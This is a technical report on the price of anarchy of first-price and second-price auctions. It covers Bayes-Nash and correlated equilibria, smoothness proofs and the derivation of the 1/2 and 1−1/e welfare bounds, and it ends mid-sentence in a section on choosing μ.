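# Robust price of anarchy in first-price and second-price auctions: deriving worst-case efficiency bounds

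## First-price and second-price auctions and how their efficiency is measured

The price of anarchy of an auction compares the total value bidders get at the worst equilibrium with the most they could have got. An equilibrium is, roughly, a pattern of bidding in which no bidder would gain by changing only her own bids. A robust price of anarchy is a bound on this measure whose proof covers many kinds of equilibrium, so it holds even when an analyst knows little about what bidders believe or how they choose their bids.

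Much of the theory concerns two sealed-bid auctions for a single item. In both, bidders submit their bids without seeing one another's, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the highest rival bid in a second-price auction. The first-price auction is the more familiar of the two, and *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) lists Google Ad Manager among the online advertising exchanges that have adopted it.

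### Values, utilities and welfare

Suppose n bidders compete for one item. Bidder i has a value v_i for the item, the most she would pay for it, which only she knows. She submits a bid b_i. If she wins and pays p, her utility is v_i − p; if she loses, it is zero. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear, meaning that a unit of money counts the same however much the bidder has. This assumption leaves out risk aversion and budgets.

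Social welfare is the value that the winner places on the item. Write x_i(b) = 1 if bidder i wins when the bids are b = (b_1, …, b_n), and 0 otherwise. Then

SW(b; v) = v_1·x_1(b) + … + v_n·x_n(b).

The price does not appear in this formula because welfare is the sum of the bidders' utilities and the seller's revenue, and the seller receives whatever the winner pays. If a bidder with value 10 wins at a price of 6, she gains 4 and the seller gains 6. At a price of 9, she gains 1 and the seller gains 9. Welfare is 10 in both cases. For a single item, the maximum welfare, Opt(v), is the highest value among the bidders, so the auction loses welfare only when a bidder with a lower value wins.

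### Bidding one's value, and bidding less

In a second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid her value. The argument goes back to William Vickrey, the economist who proposed the rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Let v be her value and r the highest rival bid. If she bids v, she wins when r is below v and gains v − r. If she bids less, she pays the same price when she still wins, but she misses a profitable purchase when r lies between her bid and v. If she bids more than v, she wins additional auctions only when r exceeds v, and in those she pays more than the item is worth to her.

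In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid ever does better and every other bid does worse against some rival bids. If all bidders follow this strategy, the item goes to the bidder with the highest value and welfare is optimal. Second-price auctions also have inefficient equilibria, but these require someone to bid above their value. Vickrey also noted that the seller could plant a fake bid just under the top one to push up the price, and that the argument for bidding one's value fails if bidders collude.

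Choosing a bid is harder in a first-price auction. A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so she bids below it, which is called shading. A lower bid increases her profit if she wins but reduces her chance of winning. Her best bid depends on how the others bid, and their bids depend on how they expect her to bid.

### Equilibrium, and the case of identical bidders

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only her own. In an auction the bidders usually do not know one another's values, so the standard model adds beliefs. Each bidder i draws her value from a probability distribution F_i, independently of the others, and everyone knows all the distributions (together, the prior). A strategy is now a function s_i that turns each possible value into a bid. The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium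 if, for every bidder i, every value v_i and every alternative bid b′,

E[u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(b′, s_−i(v_−i); v_i) | v_i],

where the subscript −i stands for all bidders other than i, and the expectation runs over their values. In words: given her own value, each bidder already makes her best bid on average against the bids that the others' strategies produce.

The simplest first-price example has two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], and Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in their survey *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, solve it by guess and check. Guess that both use the same increasing function s. A bidder with value v who bids as though her value were z beats every rival whose value is below z, which happens with probability z, so she expects

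(v − s(z))·z.

At equilibrium, z = v must be her best choice. Setting the derivative of her expected payoff to zero there gives v = (v·s(v))′. Integrating gives v·s(v) = v²/2 plus a constant, which is zero because s(0) = 0. So s(v) = v/2, meaning each bidder bids half her value.

For example, a bidder whose value is 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected utility of 0.32. Bidding 0.3 would lower her probability of winning to 0.6 and her expected utility to 0.30. Bidding 0.5 would guarantee a win but also give an expected utility of 0.30. Since both bidders bid half their values, the bidder with the higher value always wins and the outcome is fully efficient.

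With N bidders on the same interval, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, so bidders shade less as N grows. Vickrey derived this formula in 1961 and observed that in this case the seller receives the same price on average under both payment rules (1/3 for two bidders). More generally, whenever all bidders draw their values independently from one common distribution, the first-price auction has a unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and it is efficient because the bidder with the highest value wins.

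### What changes when bidders differ

Now let the weaker bidder's value be uniform on [0,1] and the stronger bidder's uniform on [0,2]. Vickrey proved, without solving for the bids, that no equilibrium of the first-price auction is efficient in this case. If the bidder with the higher value always won, both bidders would have to use the same bid function on the values they share, and the equilibrium conditions would force them to bid half their value, up to a value of 1. The weaker bidder would then never bid more than 1/2, so the stronger bidder would have no reason to bid more than 1/2 when her value is above 1, and half of all her bids would be exactly 1/2. But then a weaker bidder with a value close to 1 would gain by bidding slightly more than 1/2 and beating all of those bids, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

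Vickrey could not solve for the actual equilibrium; the differential equation he reached, he wrote, "resists solution by analytical methods". Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik (1967), in *Toward a study of bidding processes part IV*, extended his work to unequal intervals, and the closed form comes from them. With values on [0,1] and [0,2], the weaker bidder (1) and the stronger bidder (2) bid

s_1(v_1) = (4 / 3v_1) · (1 − √(1 − 3v_1²/4))

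s_2(v_2) = (4 / 3v_2) · (√(1 + 3v_2²/4) − 1).

Both bid between 0 and 2/3, but they get there at different speeds.

| Value | Weaker bidder's bid | Stronger bidder's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.361 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.568 |
| 2.0 | – | 0.667 |

The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition than she would against a copy of herself, so she bids more than half her value. The stronger bidder faces weaker competition, so she bids less than half of hers. As a result, the item can go to the bidder who values it less. For example, a weaker bidder with value 0.8 bids about 0.46 and beats a stronger bidder with value 1, who bids about 0.43. Welfare in that sale is 0.8, when it could have been 1.

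Under these formulas, the two bids tie when 1/v_1² − 1/v_2² = 3/4, so a weaker bidder with value 0.8 outbids any rival whose value is below about 1.11, even one who values the item more. Over all draws of the two values, the bidder with the lower value wins with probability 1/12.

### Why one seldom solves for the equilibrium

It helps to see why this example can be solved at all. Let v_1(b) and v_2(b) be the values at which the two bidders bid b. Each bidder's first-order condition contains the other's unknown function, and Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, start from this pair of equations, which for intervals beginning at zero reads

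v_1′(b)·(v_2(b) − b) = v_1(b)

v_2′(b)·(v_1(b) − b) = v_2(b).

With identical bidders, the two equations reduce to one, which v(b) = 2b solves. With different bidders they stay coupled, and the highest bid, which both bidders must reach at their top values, is unknown at the start. For uniform distributions, adding the equations shows that the derivative of v_1·v_2 equals the derivative of b·(v_1 + v_2). The two expressions are therefore equal, and substituting the top values 1 and 2 gives a highest bid of 2/3. Most other distributions have no such shortcut. Even for two bidders with arbitrary uniform intervals, Kaplan and Zamir's general solution came more than forty years after Vickrey posed the problem.

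Small changes to the prior can also affect what kind of equilibrium arises. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives two examples with two bidders, Alice, whose value everybody knows, and Bob, whose value is uniform on [0,1]. If Alice's value is 2, there is an efficient equilibrium in which she always bids 1 and always wins. If her value is 1, every equilibrium is inefficient and involves random bidding. In the simplest one, Alice bids randomly between 1/2 and 3/4, and when Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time.

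Computer scientists have asked whether algorithms can compute equilibria that have no known formula. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied auctions with a finite set of allowed bids, in which two bidders may hold different beliefs about a third. They proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. They offer this as a reason why economists have found so few closed forms, but it is only suggestive, because the proof needs bidders' beliefs to differ and the standard model gives all bidders the same beliefs. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has since given efficient algorithms for bidders who draw independent values from one common distribution. The case that matters most for auction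 efficiency has independent values and shared beliefs, but bidders whose value distributions differ. Under the usual random tie-breaking, nobody has yet found either an efficient algorithm that works in general for this case or a proof that it is hard.

Even a fast algorithm for computing equilibria would describe only one market at a time. A guarantee for the auction rule has to hold for every number of bidders and every set of distributions, so it can't be established by solving individual cases. It can instead be derived from the defining property of an equilibrium, that no bidder can gain by switching to another bid. If we choose an alternative bid that is easy to analyse and work out the least it would earn a bidder, her equilibrium utility must be at least that high. These lower bounds on utility can be enough to limit how much welfare the auction loses, even when the equilibrium bids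 are unknown.

### The price of anarchy

Earlier economic work on first-price auctions mostly looked for conditions under which the outcome is fully efficient. Jin and Lu point out that a yes-or-no test misses a good deal: when the highest value is 1, losing to a bidder with value 0.99 and losing to a bidder with value 0.01 are both failures, and they are very different failures. The price of anarchy puts a number on the difference. For one prior F it is the smallest value, over all Bayes-Nash equilibria s, of

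E[SW(s(v); v)] / E[Opt(v)].

The price of anarchy of an auction format is the smallest ratio of expected equilibrium welfare to expected optimal welfare over every prior and every number of bidders. Any market that fits the model therefore achieves at least this share of the optimal expected welfare when its bidders are in equilibrium.

In the auction with intervals [0,1] and [0,2], the expected value of the higher of the two bidders' values is 13/12, or about 1.083, and expected welfare at the equilibrium is about 1.063. Kaplan and Zamir show that the equilibrium is unique, so the price of anarchy for this prior is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.98. The loss in a single sale can be much larger. A weaker bidder with a value just under 1 can beat a stronger one with a value just under 2, which wastes almost half of the available value. Such draws are rare, and the price of anarchy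 bounds only the average loss.

The measure comes from research on network routing. In *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009; conference version 1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied how much a network such as the internet loses when its users route traffic selfishly. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best Nash equilibrium, in the hope of steering users towards it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to know how much is lost without any coordination. They first called the measure the "coordination ratio" and later adopted "price of anarchy", a name Papadimitriou had introduced in 2001.

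Users who share network links bear costs, so the worst equilibrium costs at least as much as the optimum and the ratio of the two is at least 1. For two identical links it is 3/2. For auctions, many authors similarly divide optimal welfare by equilibrium welfare. Others, including Roughgarden and colleagues and Jin and Lu, divide equilibrium welfare by optimal welfare and get a fraction of at most 1. The two numbers are reciprocals, so an auction whose worst equilibrium achieves half the optimal welfare has a price of anarchy of 2 under the first convention and 1/2 under the second. A proof that the ratio is at most 2 therefore also proves that the fraction is at least 1/2. From here on, this report uses the fraction and gives the reciprocal in brackets where the original work states its result that way.

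## Deciding which equilibria and beliefs the bound must cover

An analyst predicting an auction's efficiency usually does not know which equilibrium the bidders will play or what they know about one another. A price-of-anarchy bound takes the worst case over both. If the worst combination of equilibrium and beliefs that she allows for achieves 63% of optimal welfare, every combination she allows for achieves at least 63%, so she does not need to know which one occurs. The guarantee does not apply to combinations she left out, so anyone who derives or cites a bound has to state which equilibria and beliefs it covers.

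Even an auction with one item and two bidders can have many equilibria. Suppose Alice values the item at 1 and Bob at 2, both know both values, and Bob wins ties. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) uses this case to show that in a first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for both to bid the same amount, anywhere from 1 to 2. Bob cannot lower his bid without losing, and Alice would have to pay more than the item is worth to her to win. Welfare is 2 in all of these equilibria, but the seller's revenue can be anything from 1 to 2.

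### Equilibria, from pure Nash to coarse correlated

In a pure Nash equilibrium such as these, each bidder submits one definite bid. In a mixed Nash equilibrium bidders may randomize, but each does so independently. A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a whole list of bids b from a joint distribution D, which everyone knows, and privately recommends to each bidder her own entry b_i. The distribution D is a correlated equilibrium if, for every bidder i and every function d that turns a recommended bid into another bid,

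E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ E[u_i(d(b_i), b_−i; v_i)].

No bidder can gain by disobeying, even if she adapts her disobedience to what the mediator has told her. A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to withstand fixed bids. For every bidder i and every single bid b′,

E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ E[u_i(b′, b_−i; v_i)].

Here the bidder must either follow whatever recommendation comes or commit to b′ before hearing it.

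Feldman and colleagues give an example with two bidders, Alice and Bob. The mediator draws one of six pairs of bids, and in each pair the loser bids just below the winner.

| Probability | Winner | Price (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Alice | 0 |
| 2% | Alice | 0.1 |
| 3% | Bob | 0.5 |
| 11% | Bob | 0.8 |
| 19% | Bob | 0.9 |
| 63% | Bob | 1 |

Alice's expected profit is 0.02 · 1 + 0.02 · 0.9 = 0.038. Her best fixed bid, just above 0.9, would win 37% of the time at a profit of 0.1 and earn 0.037. Bob's expected profit is 1.016, and always bidding 1 would earn him 1. Neither would gain by committing to a fixed bid, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because when the mediator tells Alice to bid just under 0.5, she can infer that Bob is bidding 0.5 and could earn almost 0.5 by bidding slightly more. Because Alice wins 4% of the time, expected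 welfare is 1.96 instead of 2. The seller's expected revenue is about 0.91, less than in any of the pure equilibria.

Each concept includes the narrower ones. A pure equilibrium is a mixed one without randomness, a mixed equilibrium is a correlated one in which the bids happen to be independent, and a correlated equilibrium withstands fixed bids because a fixed bid is one possible function d. So

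pure Nash ⊆ mixed Nash ⊆ correlated ⊆ coarse correlated.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, uses one small game to separate pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a player's cost is the number of players on her resource. If they all choose different resources, they are in a pure equilibrium and each has a cost of 1. If each picks uniformly at random, they are in a mixed equilibrium with an expected cost of 3/2. Now suppose a mediator randomly assigns two players to one resource and the other two to separate resources. This is a correlated equilibrium, also with an expected cost of 3/2, that independent choices could not produce. If the mediator does the same but uses only resources {0, 2, 4} or only {1, 3, 5}, with equal probability, the result is a coarse correlated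 equilibrium but not a correlated one, because a player sent to resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and would gain by moving there.

Covering the larger sets is useful because some games have no pure Nash equilibrium, and mixed ones are hard to compute in general, whereas algorithms can find correlated equilibria quickly. Coarse correlated equilibria can also arise without a mediator. If bidders repeat an auction many times and each does about as well on average as her best fixed bid would have done (the no-regret property), the record of their bids approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium. The concept is less convincing as a prediction for a single sale. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, calls it usually unnatural, since it requires a player to follow a recommendation even when she would gain by ignoring it after seeing it.

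### What bidders know about each other

In the examples above, everyone knows everyone's value. This is the special case of the Bayes-Nash model in which each distribution puts all its weight on one number. The model assumes independent values, but values may also be correlated, so that a bidder who finds the item valuable can infer that her rivals probably do too. Bidders may also receive signals about one another, for instance from a rival's past bids. An information structure specifies, for every list of values, how likely each bidder is to receive each signal.

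The analyst rarely knows what signals the bidders have, but a short argument removes the need to know. Suppose a bidder with value v_i sees a signal t and makes her best bid given both. Then for each t she expects at least as much as any fixed bid b′ would earn. Averaging over t gives

E[u_i(b; v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(b′, b_−i; v_i) | v_i],

in which the signal no longer appears. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2023), in *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria*, build on this inequality. They treat an equilibrium as any joint distribution of values and bids that satisfies it, however the values and bids depend on one another. Their definition includes every Bayes-Nash equilibrium under every information structure, and coarse correlated equilibria as well. One restriction remains, which is that values are private: a signal may inform a bidder about her rivals but not about what the item is worth to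 her. An oil field whose size every bidder has to estimate therefore falls outside the definition.

Fujii identifies several versions of "Bayes correlated equilibrium" for bidders with private information, and they are not equivalent. They differ partly in what the mediator knows. If the mediator draws a complete plan for each bidder, from values to bids, without seeing any values, then Alice's bid cannot depend on Bob's value. If the mediator first asks the bidders for their values, Alice's bid can depend on Bob's value, but the equilibrium must also ensure that nobody gains by misreporting. Fujii extends most smoothness bounds from Bayes-Nash equilibria to equilibria in which nobody gains by misreporting or disobeying, provided a mediator could also have produced them with plans drawn in advance. The proof assumes independent values.

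Covering more equilibria and beliefs can lower the guarantee but never raise it, because the minimum over a larger set is never above the minimum over a smaller one. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) lists the worst case at Bayes-Nash equilibria of the first-price auction as about 86% of optimal welfare when values are independent and about 63% when they may be correlated. A larger set does not always lower the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues proved that, with known values, correlated equilibria of this auction are as efficient as pure ones. It makes sense to choose the smallest set that is defensible for the market in question. For advertising auctions in which software adjusts its bids thousands of times a day, that probably means coarse correlated equilibria. For a single sale among strangers, Bayes-Nash equilibria may be enough.

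### Smoothness and the robust price of anarchy

Roughgarden's method proves one bound for all four equilibrium concepts at once. Take any game in which player i chooses s_i and receives the payoff Π_i(s), and let W(s) be welfare. In an auction W(s) is at least the sum of the payoffs, since it also includes the seller's revenue. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s).

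On the left, each player in turn switches alone to her part of s* while the others stay at s, and the sum adds up what the switchers earn. Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* an outcome with optimal welfare. Then

W(s) ≥ Σ_i Π_i(s) ≥ Σ_i Π_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s),

and rearranging gives W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(s*). With λ = μ = 1, for example, every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Roughgarden defines the robust price of anarchy of such a game as the largest value of λ/(1 + μ) over all pairs (λ, μ) for which the game is smooth.

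The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, in the middle inequality, to rule out a gain from the fixed deviation s*_i. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out gains from every fixed deviation, so taking expectations on each line proves the same bound for it. If the deviation may also depend on the player's current action, the smoothness inequality is easier to satisfy. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) shows that the resulting bound still holds for correlated equilibria but can fail for coarse correlated ones.

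Auctions need a small relaxation of the definition, because the inequality can fail for some choices of the alternative bids s*. Roughgarden's example is a second-price auction with values 1 and 2. Under the bids (1, 2/3), the first bidder wins and welfare is 1. Under the alternative bids (0, 1/3), the second bidder would win and welfare would be 2, the optimum. A bidder who switches alone to the alternative bid loses and earns 0, but smoothness with λ = μ = 1 requires the two bidders' earnings from switching to total at least 2 − 1 = 1. The proof needs the inequality for only one optimal s*, so the analyst can choose a better one. If the second bidder's alternative is to bid her value, she wins at a price of 1 and earns the required 1. The version of smoothness for auctions in the next section allows this choice and replaces μ·W(s) with μ times the seller's revenue.

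The robust price of anarchy is the best bound that a smoothness proof can give, and the true worst case may be better. A smoothness bound automatically holds for coarse correlated equilibria, so it can't guarantee more welfare than the worst of these achieves, even if the analyst cares only about pure equilibria. Roughgarden gives an example in which players choose among parallel network links whose costs rise linearly. Pure equilibria cost at most 4/3 of the optimum, but no smoothness argument can prove this because some mixed equilibria cost more. However, for congestion games, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, Roughgarden proved that the best smoothness bound equals the worst case over pure equilibria.

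Even with known values, a first-price auction can have a coarse correlated equilibrium that achieves only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of optimal welfare, so no smoothness argument can prove a higher guarantee. In *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions*, Hoy, Taggart and Wang (2018) proved a guarantee of 74.3% for Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values without using smoothness. Later work showed that the exact figure for this setting is 86%.

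### Two meanings of "robust"

Hartline, Hoy and Taggart use "robust" differently. They define the robust efficiency of an auction as the worst ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare over a chosen family of value distributions and, for each distribution, a chosen family of equilibria. This ratio depends on the auction and the chosen families, not on a proof technique, and a smoothness bound is one way to estimate it from below. Hartline and colleagues estimate it from below by separating the loss due to competition between bidders from the loss due to each bidder's uncertainty.

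The two meanings give the same number for the first-price auction if the families include correlated values, because the bound of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) is then exact. They differ for Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values, where the robust price of anarchy is still 63% but the robust efficiency is 86%.

The next two sections use Roughgarden's meaning to prove a smoothness bound and extend it. The two sections on tightness after that cover the actual worst case over a stated family, as Hartline and colleagues do. The bounds for second-price rules, many items, budgets and identical units are again proven guarantees, and count as exact only where an example matches them.

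### What the measure leaves out

Both versions describe the worst case, which can be much worse than the typical case. For example, the auction with values on [0,1] and [0,2] loses only about 2%. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) warns that a possible loss of 37%, or even 13.5%, might deter a platform from using a first-price auction.

The measure also does not show how likely the bad equilibrium is. Jin and Lu observe that the worst known example with independent values also has fully efficient equilibria, but better coordination among bidders cannot improve the guarantee. They computed the price of stability, which takes the best equilibrium for each prior and then the worst case over priors, and found that it is the same as the price of anarchy, 86%. By changing the example slightly, they eliminated every equilibrium except an inefficient one, while keeping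 welfare as close as they liked to the worst case. Priors like the one in the example may be rare in practice, however.

Revenue can be low even when welfare is optimal. Feldman and colleagues construct a coarse correlated equilibrium between two bidders with the same value. Welfare is optimal whoever wins, but the seller receives only 1 − 2/e of that value, or about 26%. Hartline and colleagues prove that the first-price auction guarantees about 32% of the best achievable revenue if the seller sets a suitable minimum price for each bidder, values are independent with well-behaved distributions, and bidders don't learn about one another's values through a mediator or from each other. Without this last condition, equilibria with very low revenue are possible.

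Finally, a bound on equilibria is of little use if bidders never reach one. Covering coarse correlated equilibria helps, because no-regret learners approach them. However, according to a commentary on Roughgarden's result in Communications of the ACM, smoothness may be insufficient for players who keep switching to their current best response. Small mistakes lower the bound only slightly. If each player earns at least 90% of what any fixed deviation would bring, Roughgarden's guarantee for λ = μ = 1 falls from 50% to about 47% of optimal welfare. Some first-price auctions have no exact equilibrium because of the way they break ties, so a bound on the worst equilibrium covers no outcome in those auctions. For independent values, Jin and Lu show that some approximate equilibrium always achieves at least 86% of optimal welfare.

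### Ratios and absolute guarantees

Economists who work on robust mechanism design also take worst cases over information, but they usually bound an amount of money instead of a ratio. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) fix a symmetric prior over values, which may be correlated, and find the lowest distribution of winning bids that any information structure and equilibrium can produce. In that worst case, bidders are indifferent between their equilibrium bids and all higher ones. A seller who knows the prior can use this result to calculate the least revenue she can expect.

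Hartline and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that an absolute worst case tends to come from settings where even the best auction achieves little. If an item may be worth about $10 or about $1,000, the lowest revenue comes from the $10 market, and an analyst learns almost nothing from it about the $1,000 market. A ratio does not change when all values are multiplied by 100, so it gives a meaningful guarantee for both markets, but the seller cannot learn from it how much money to expect.

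Bergemann and colleagues allow one bidder's information to affect what the item is worth to another, which Hartline and colleagues exclude. With private values, however, Hartline and colleagues cover more equilibria, including coarse ones.

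## Proving a first bound from one alternative bid

In a first-price auction for one item, the easiest alternative bid to analyse is half the bidder's value. Roughgarden and colleagues use this bid to prove that every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Using a random bid instead raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

### Bidding half one's value

Let b be any list of bids and p(b) the selling price, which is the highest bid in the list. Suppose bidder i replaces her bid with v_i/2 while the others keep theirs. Then

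u_i(v_i/2, b_−i; v_i) ≥ v_i/2 − p(b).

If she wins, she pays v_i/2 and earns v_i/2, which is at least the right side because the price subtracted there is never negative. If she loses, she earns 0, and some rival has bid at least v_i/2, so p(b) is at least v_i/2 and the right side is at most 0. The original bids set p(b), so it may be the bidder's own original bid. The inequality still holds because p(b) is never below the highest rival bid.

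For example, suppose a bidder with value 100 bids 50, and take the price to be the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 30, she wins and earns 50, more than the 50 − 30 = 20 that the inequality requires. If it is 60, she loses and earns 0, which still exceeds the required 50 − 60 = −10.

We now want to add up these inequalities, but subtracting the price once for every bidder would ruin the bound. Let x*_i(v) be 1 for the bidder with the highest value (for one of them, if there is a tie) and 0 for everyone else. A bidder who bids half her value never loses money, so her utility is at least 0 as well as at least v_i/2 − p(b). Therefore

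u_i(v_i/2, b_−i; v_i) ≥ (v_i/2 − p(b)) · x*_i(v).

For the bidder with the highest value this repeats the first inequality, and for the others it says only that they earn at least 0. Summing over all bidders gives

Σ_i u_i(v_i/2, b_−i; v_i) ≥ ½·Opt(v) − p(b).

This holds for every list of values and every list of bids, however foolish. The equilibrium comes in only now. Put the equilibrium bids s(v) in place of b and take expectations over the values. Each bidder expects at least as much from her equilibrium bid as from half her value, so

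Σ_i E[u_i(s(v); v_i)] ≥ Σ_i E[u_i(v_i/2, s_−i(v_−i); v_i)] ≥ ½·E[Opt(v)] − E[p(s(v))].

Finally, add the expected revenue E[p(s(v))] to the first and last expressions. On the left, utilities plus revenue make up welfare, and on the right the price cancels:

E[SW(s(v); v)] ≥ ½·E[Opt(v)].

The proof can be very loose when the deviating bidder wins, because it counts her utility as only v_i/2 − p(b) when she earns v_i/2. For example, with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], each bidder's equilibrium bid is half her value, so the deviation changes nothing. Expected optimal welfare is 2/3, of which the seller receives 1/3 and the bidders together keep 1/3. The summed inequality gives a lower bound of only ½·2/3 − 1/3 = 0 on the bidders' total utility, so it guarantees welfare of 1/3 in an auction that achieves the full 2/3.

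### A random bid that raises the bound to 63%

To improve the bound, fix a bidder's value v and let r be the highest rival bid. The proof works with any deviation that earns at least λv − r for every r, and a larger λ gives a better guarantee.

Suppose she bids a fixed share c of her value. If r is zero, she wins and her utility plus r is (1 − c)v. If r is just above cv, she loses and the sum is about cv. The smaller of c and 1 − c is at most 1/2, so no fixed share can guarantee a sum above v/2. But when she bids half her value, the sum is well above v/2 for some values of r, as the table shows for a value of 100. By randomizing her bid, she can give up some of this excess to raise the sum where it is lowest.

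| Top rival bid r | Half bid: utility | Half bid: utility + r | Random bid: expected utility | Random bid: utility + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 33.2 | 63.2 |
| 49 | 50 | 99 | 14.2 | 63.2 |
| 51 | 0 | 51 | 12.2 | 63.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The random bid in the table keeps utility plus r constant for as long as it can. To find it, suppose she draws her bid from a density f on an interval [0, B]. Against a top rival bid of r she wins whenever her draw exceeds r, so she expects

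∫ from r to B of (v − b)·f(b) db.

We want this to fall by exactly one unit for each unit that r rises, so (v − b)·f(b) must equal 1, which gives f(b) = 1/(v − b). The probabilities have to add up to 1, and the integral of 1/(v − b) from 0 to B is ln(v/(v − B)). Setting this equal to 1 gives B = (1 − 1/e)v. With this density, the profit from winning cancels the denominator:

∫ from r to (1 − 1/e)v of (v − b)·1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − r.

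If r is above (1 − 1/e)v, she always loses and earns 0, which is more than the right side. Every bid she might draw is below her value, so she never loses money. The rest of the half-value proof works with 1 − 1/e in place of ½, so every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least 63.2% of optimal welfare.

With a value of 100, the bidder draws a bid between 0 and 63.2, and the density is e times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. Against a rival bid of 30, she wins about 64% of the time and earns 33.2 on average, exactly what the inequality requires. Bidding half her value would earn her 50, so the random bid does worse in this case. Against a rival bid of 60, she wins about 8% of the time and earns 3.2 on average, while bidding half her value earns nothing.

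The bidder doesn't have to randomize. De Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* that if a random bid achieves a certain utility on average against some distribution of rival bids, at least one of the fixed bids it draws from must achieve at least that much. The right fixed bid depends on the distribution, but an analyst who uses the random bid doesn't need to identify it.

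The argument predates the general theory around it. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) proved both the 50% and the 63% bound for first-price auctions of many items, using a random bid similar to one from earlier work by Lucier and Paes Leme. The best previous guarantee in that setting was 25%. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues, 2013) showed that no deviation guarantees more than (1 − 1/e)v − r against every r, so choosing a different bid cannot improve on 63%.

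### Smooth mechanisms

In both proofs the summed inequality has the form "utility from deviating is at least a share of optimal welfare, minus revenue". Syrgkanis and Tardos made this form into a definition in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*. A mechanism is any rule that turns the participants' actions into an allocation and payments. It is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ, μ ≥ 0, if for every list of valuations v and every list of actions a, each player has a possibly random action a*_i such that

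Σ_i u_i(a*_i, a_−i; v_i) ≥ λ·Opt(v) − μ·R(a),

where R(a) is the sum of all payments under a. The action a*_i may depend on everyone's valuations and on player i's own current action, but not on what the others are doing. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth by the half-value bid and (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth by the random one.

This inequality can be read as an approximate market-clearing condition. If each player could always obtain her part of the best allocation by paying its current price, prices would clear the market and equilibrium outcomes would be optimal. A (1, 1)-smooth mechanism has this property in aggregate. In a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism, the players can together secure a share λ of the optimal value by paying μ times the current prices.

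If players may also withdraw and pay nothing, every equilibrium of a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of optimal welfare. The proof for a pure Nash equilibrium a takes only a few lines. Welfare is utility plus revenue, and no player gains by switching to a*_i, so

SW(a) = Σ_i u_i(a) + R(a) ≥ Σ_i u_i(a*_i, a_−i) + R(a) ≥ λ·Opt(v) + (1 − μ)·R(a).

If μ ≤ 1, the last term is not negative. We can drop it, and SW(a) ≥ λ·Opt(v).

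If μ > 1, the last term is negative, so we need an upper bound on revenue. A player who paid more than her allocation was worth to her would rather withdraw, so R(a) ≤ SW(a) at an equilibrium. Substituting this gives SW(a) ≥ λ·Opt(v) − (μ − 1)·SW(a), which rearranges to SW(a) ≥ (λ/μ)·Opt(v).

The proof uses the right to withdraw only when μ > 1. Roughgarden and colleagues define smooth auctions with μ ≥ 1 and state the guarantee as λ/μ. This loses no generality, because a mechanism that satisfies the inequality with a smaller μ also satisfies it with μ = 1. Since a*_i does not depend on the others' actions, the same argument works in expectation when the others randomize. The next section extends it to learned bids and private information.

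### Choosing μ

The density 1/(v − b) belongs to a family of random bids, one for each μ > 0. Multiply the density by μ, so that the bidder draws b with density μ/(v − b). The probabilities add up to 1 if the interval ends at B = (1 − e^(−1/μ))v, because μ·ln(v/(v − B)) must equal 1. Against a top rival bid r below B she expects

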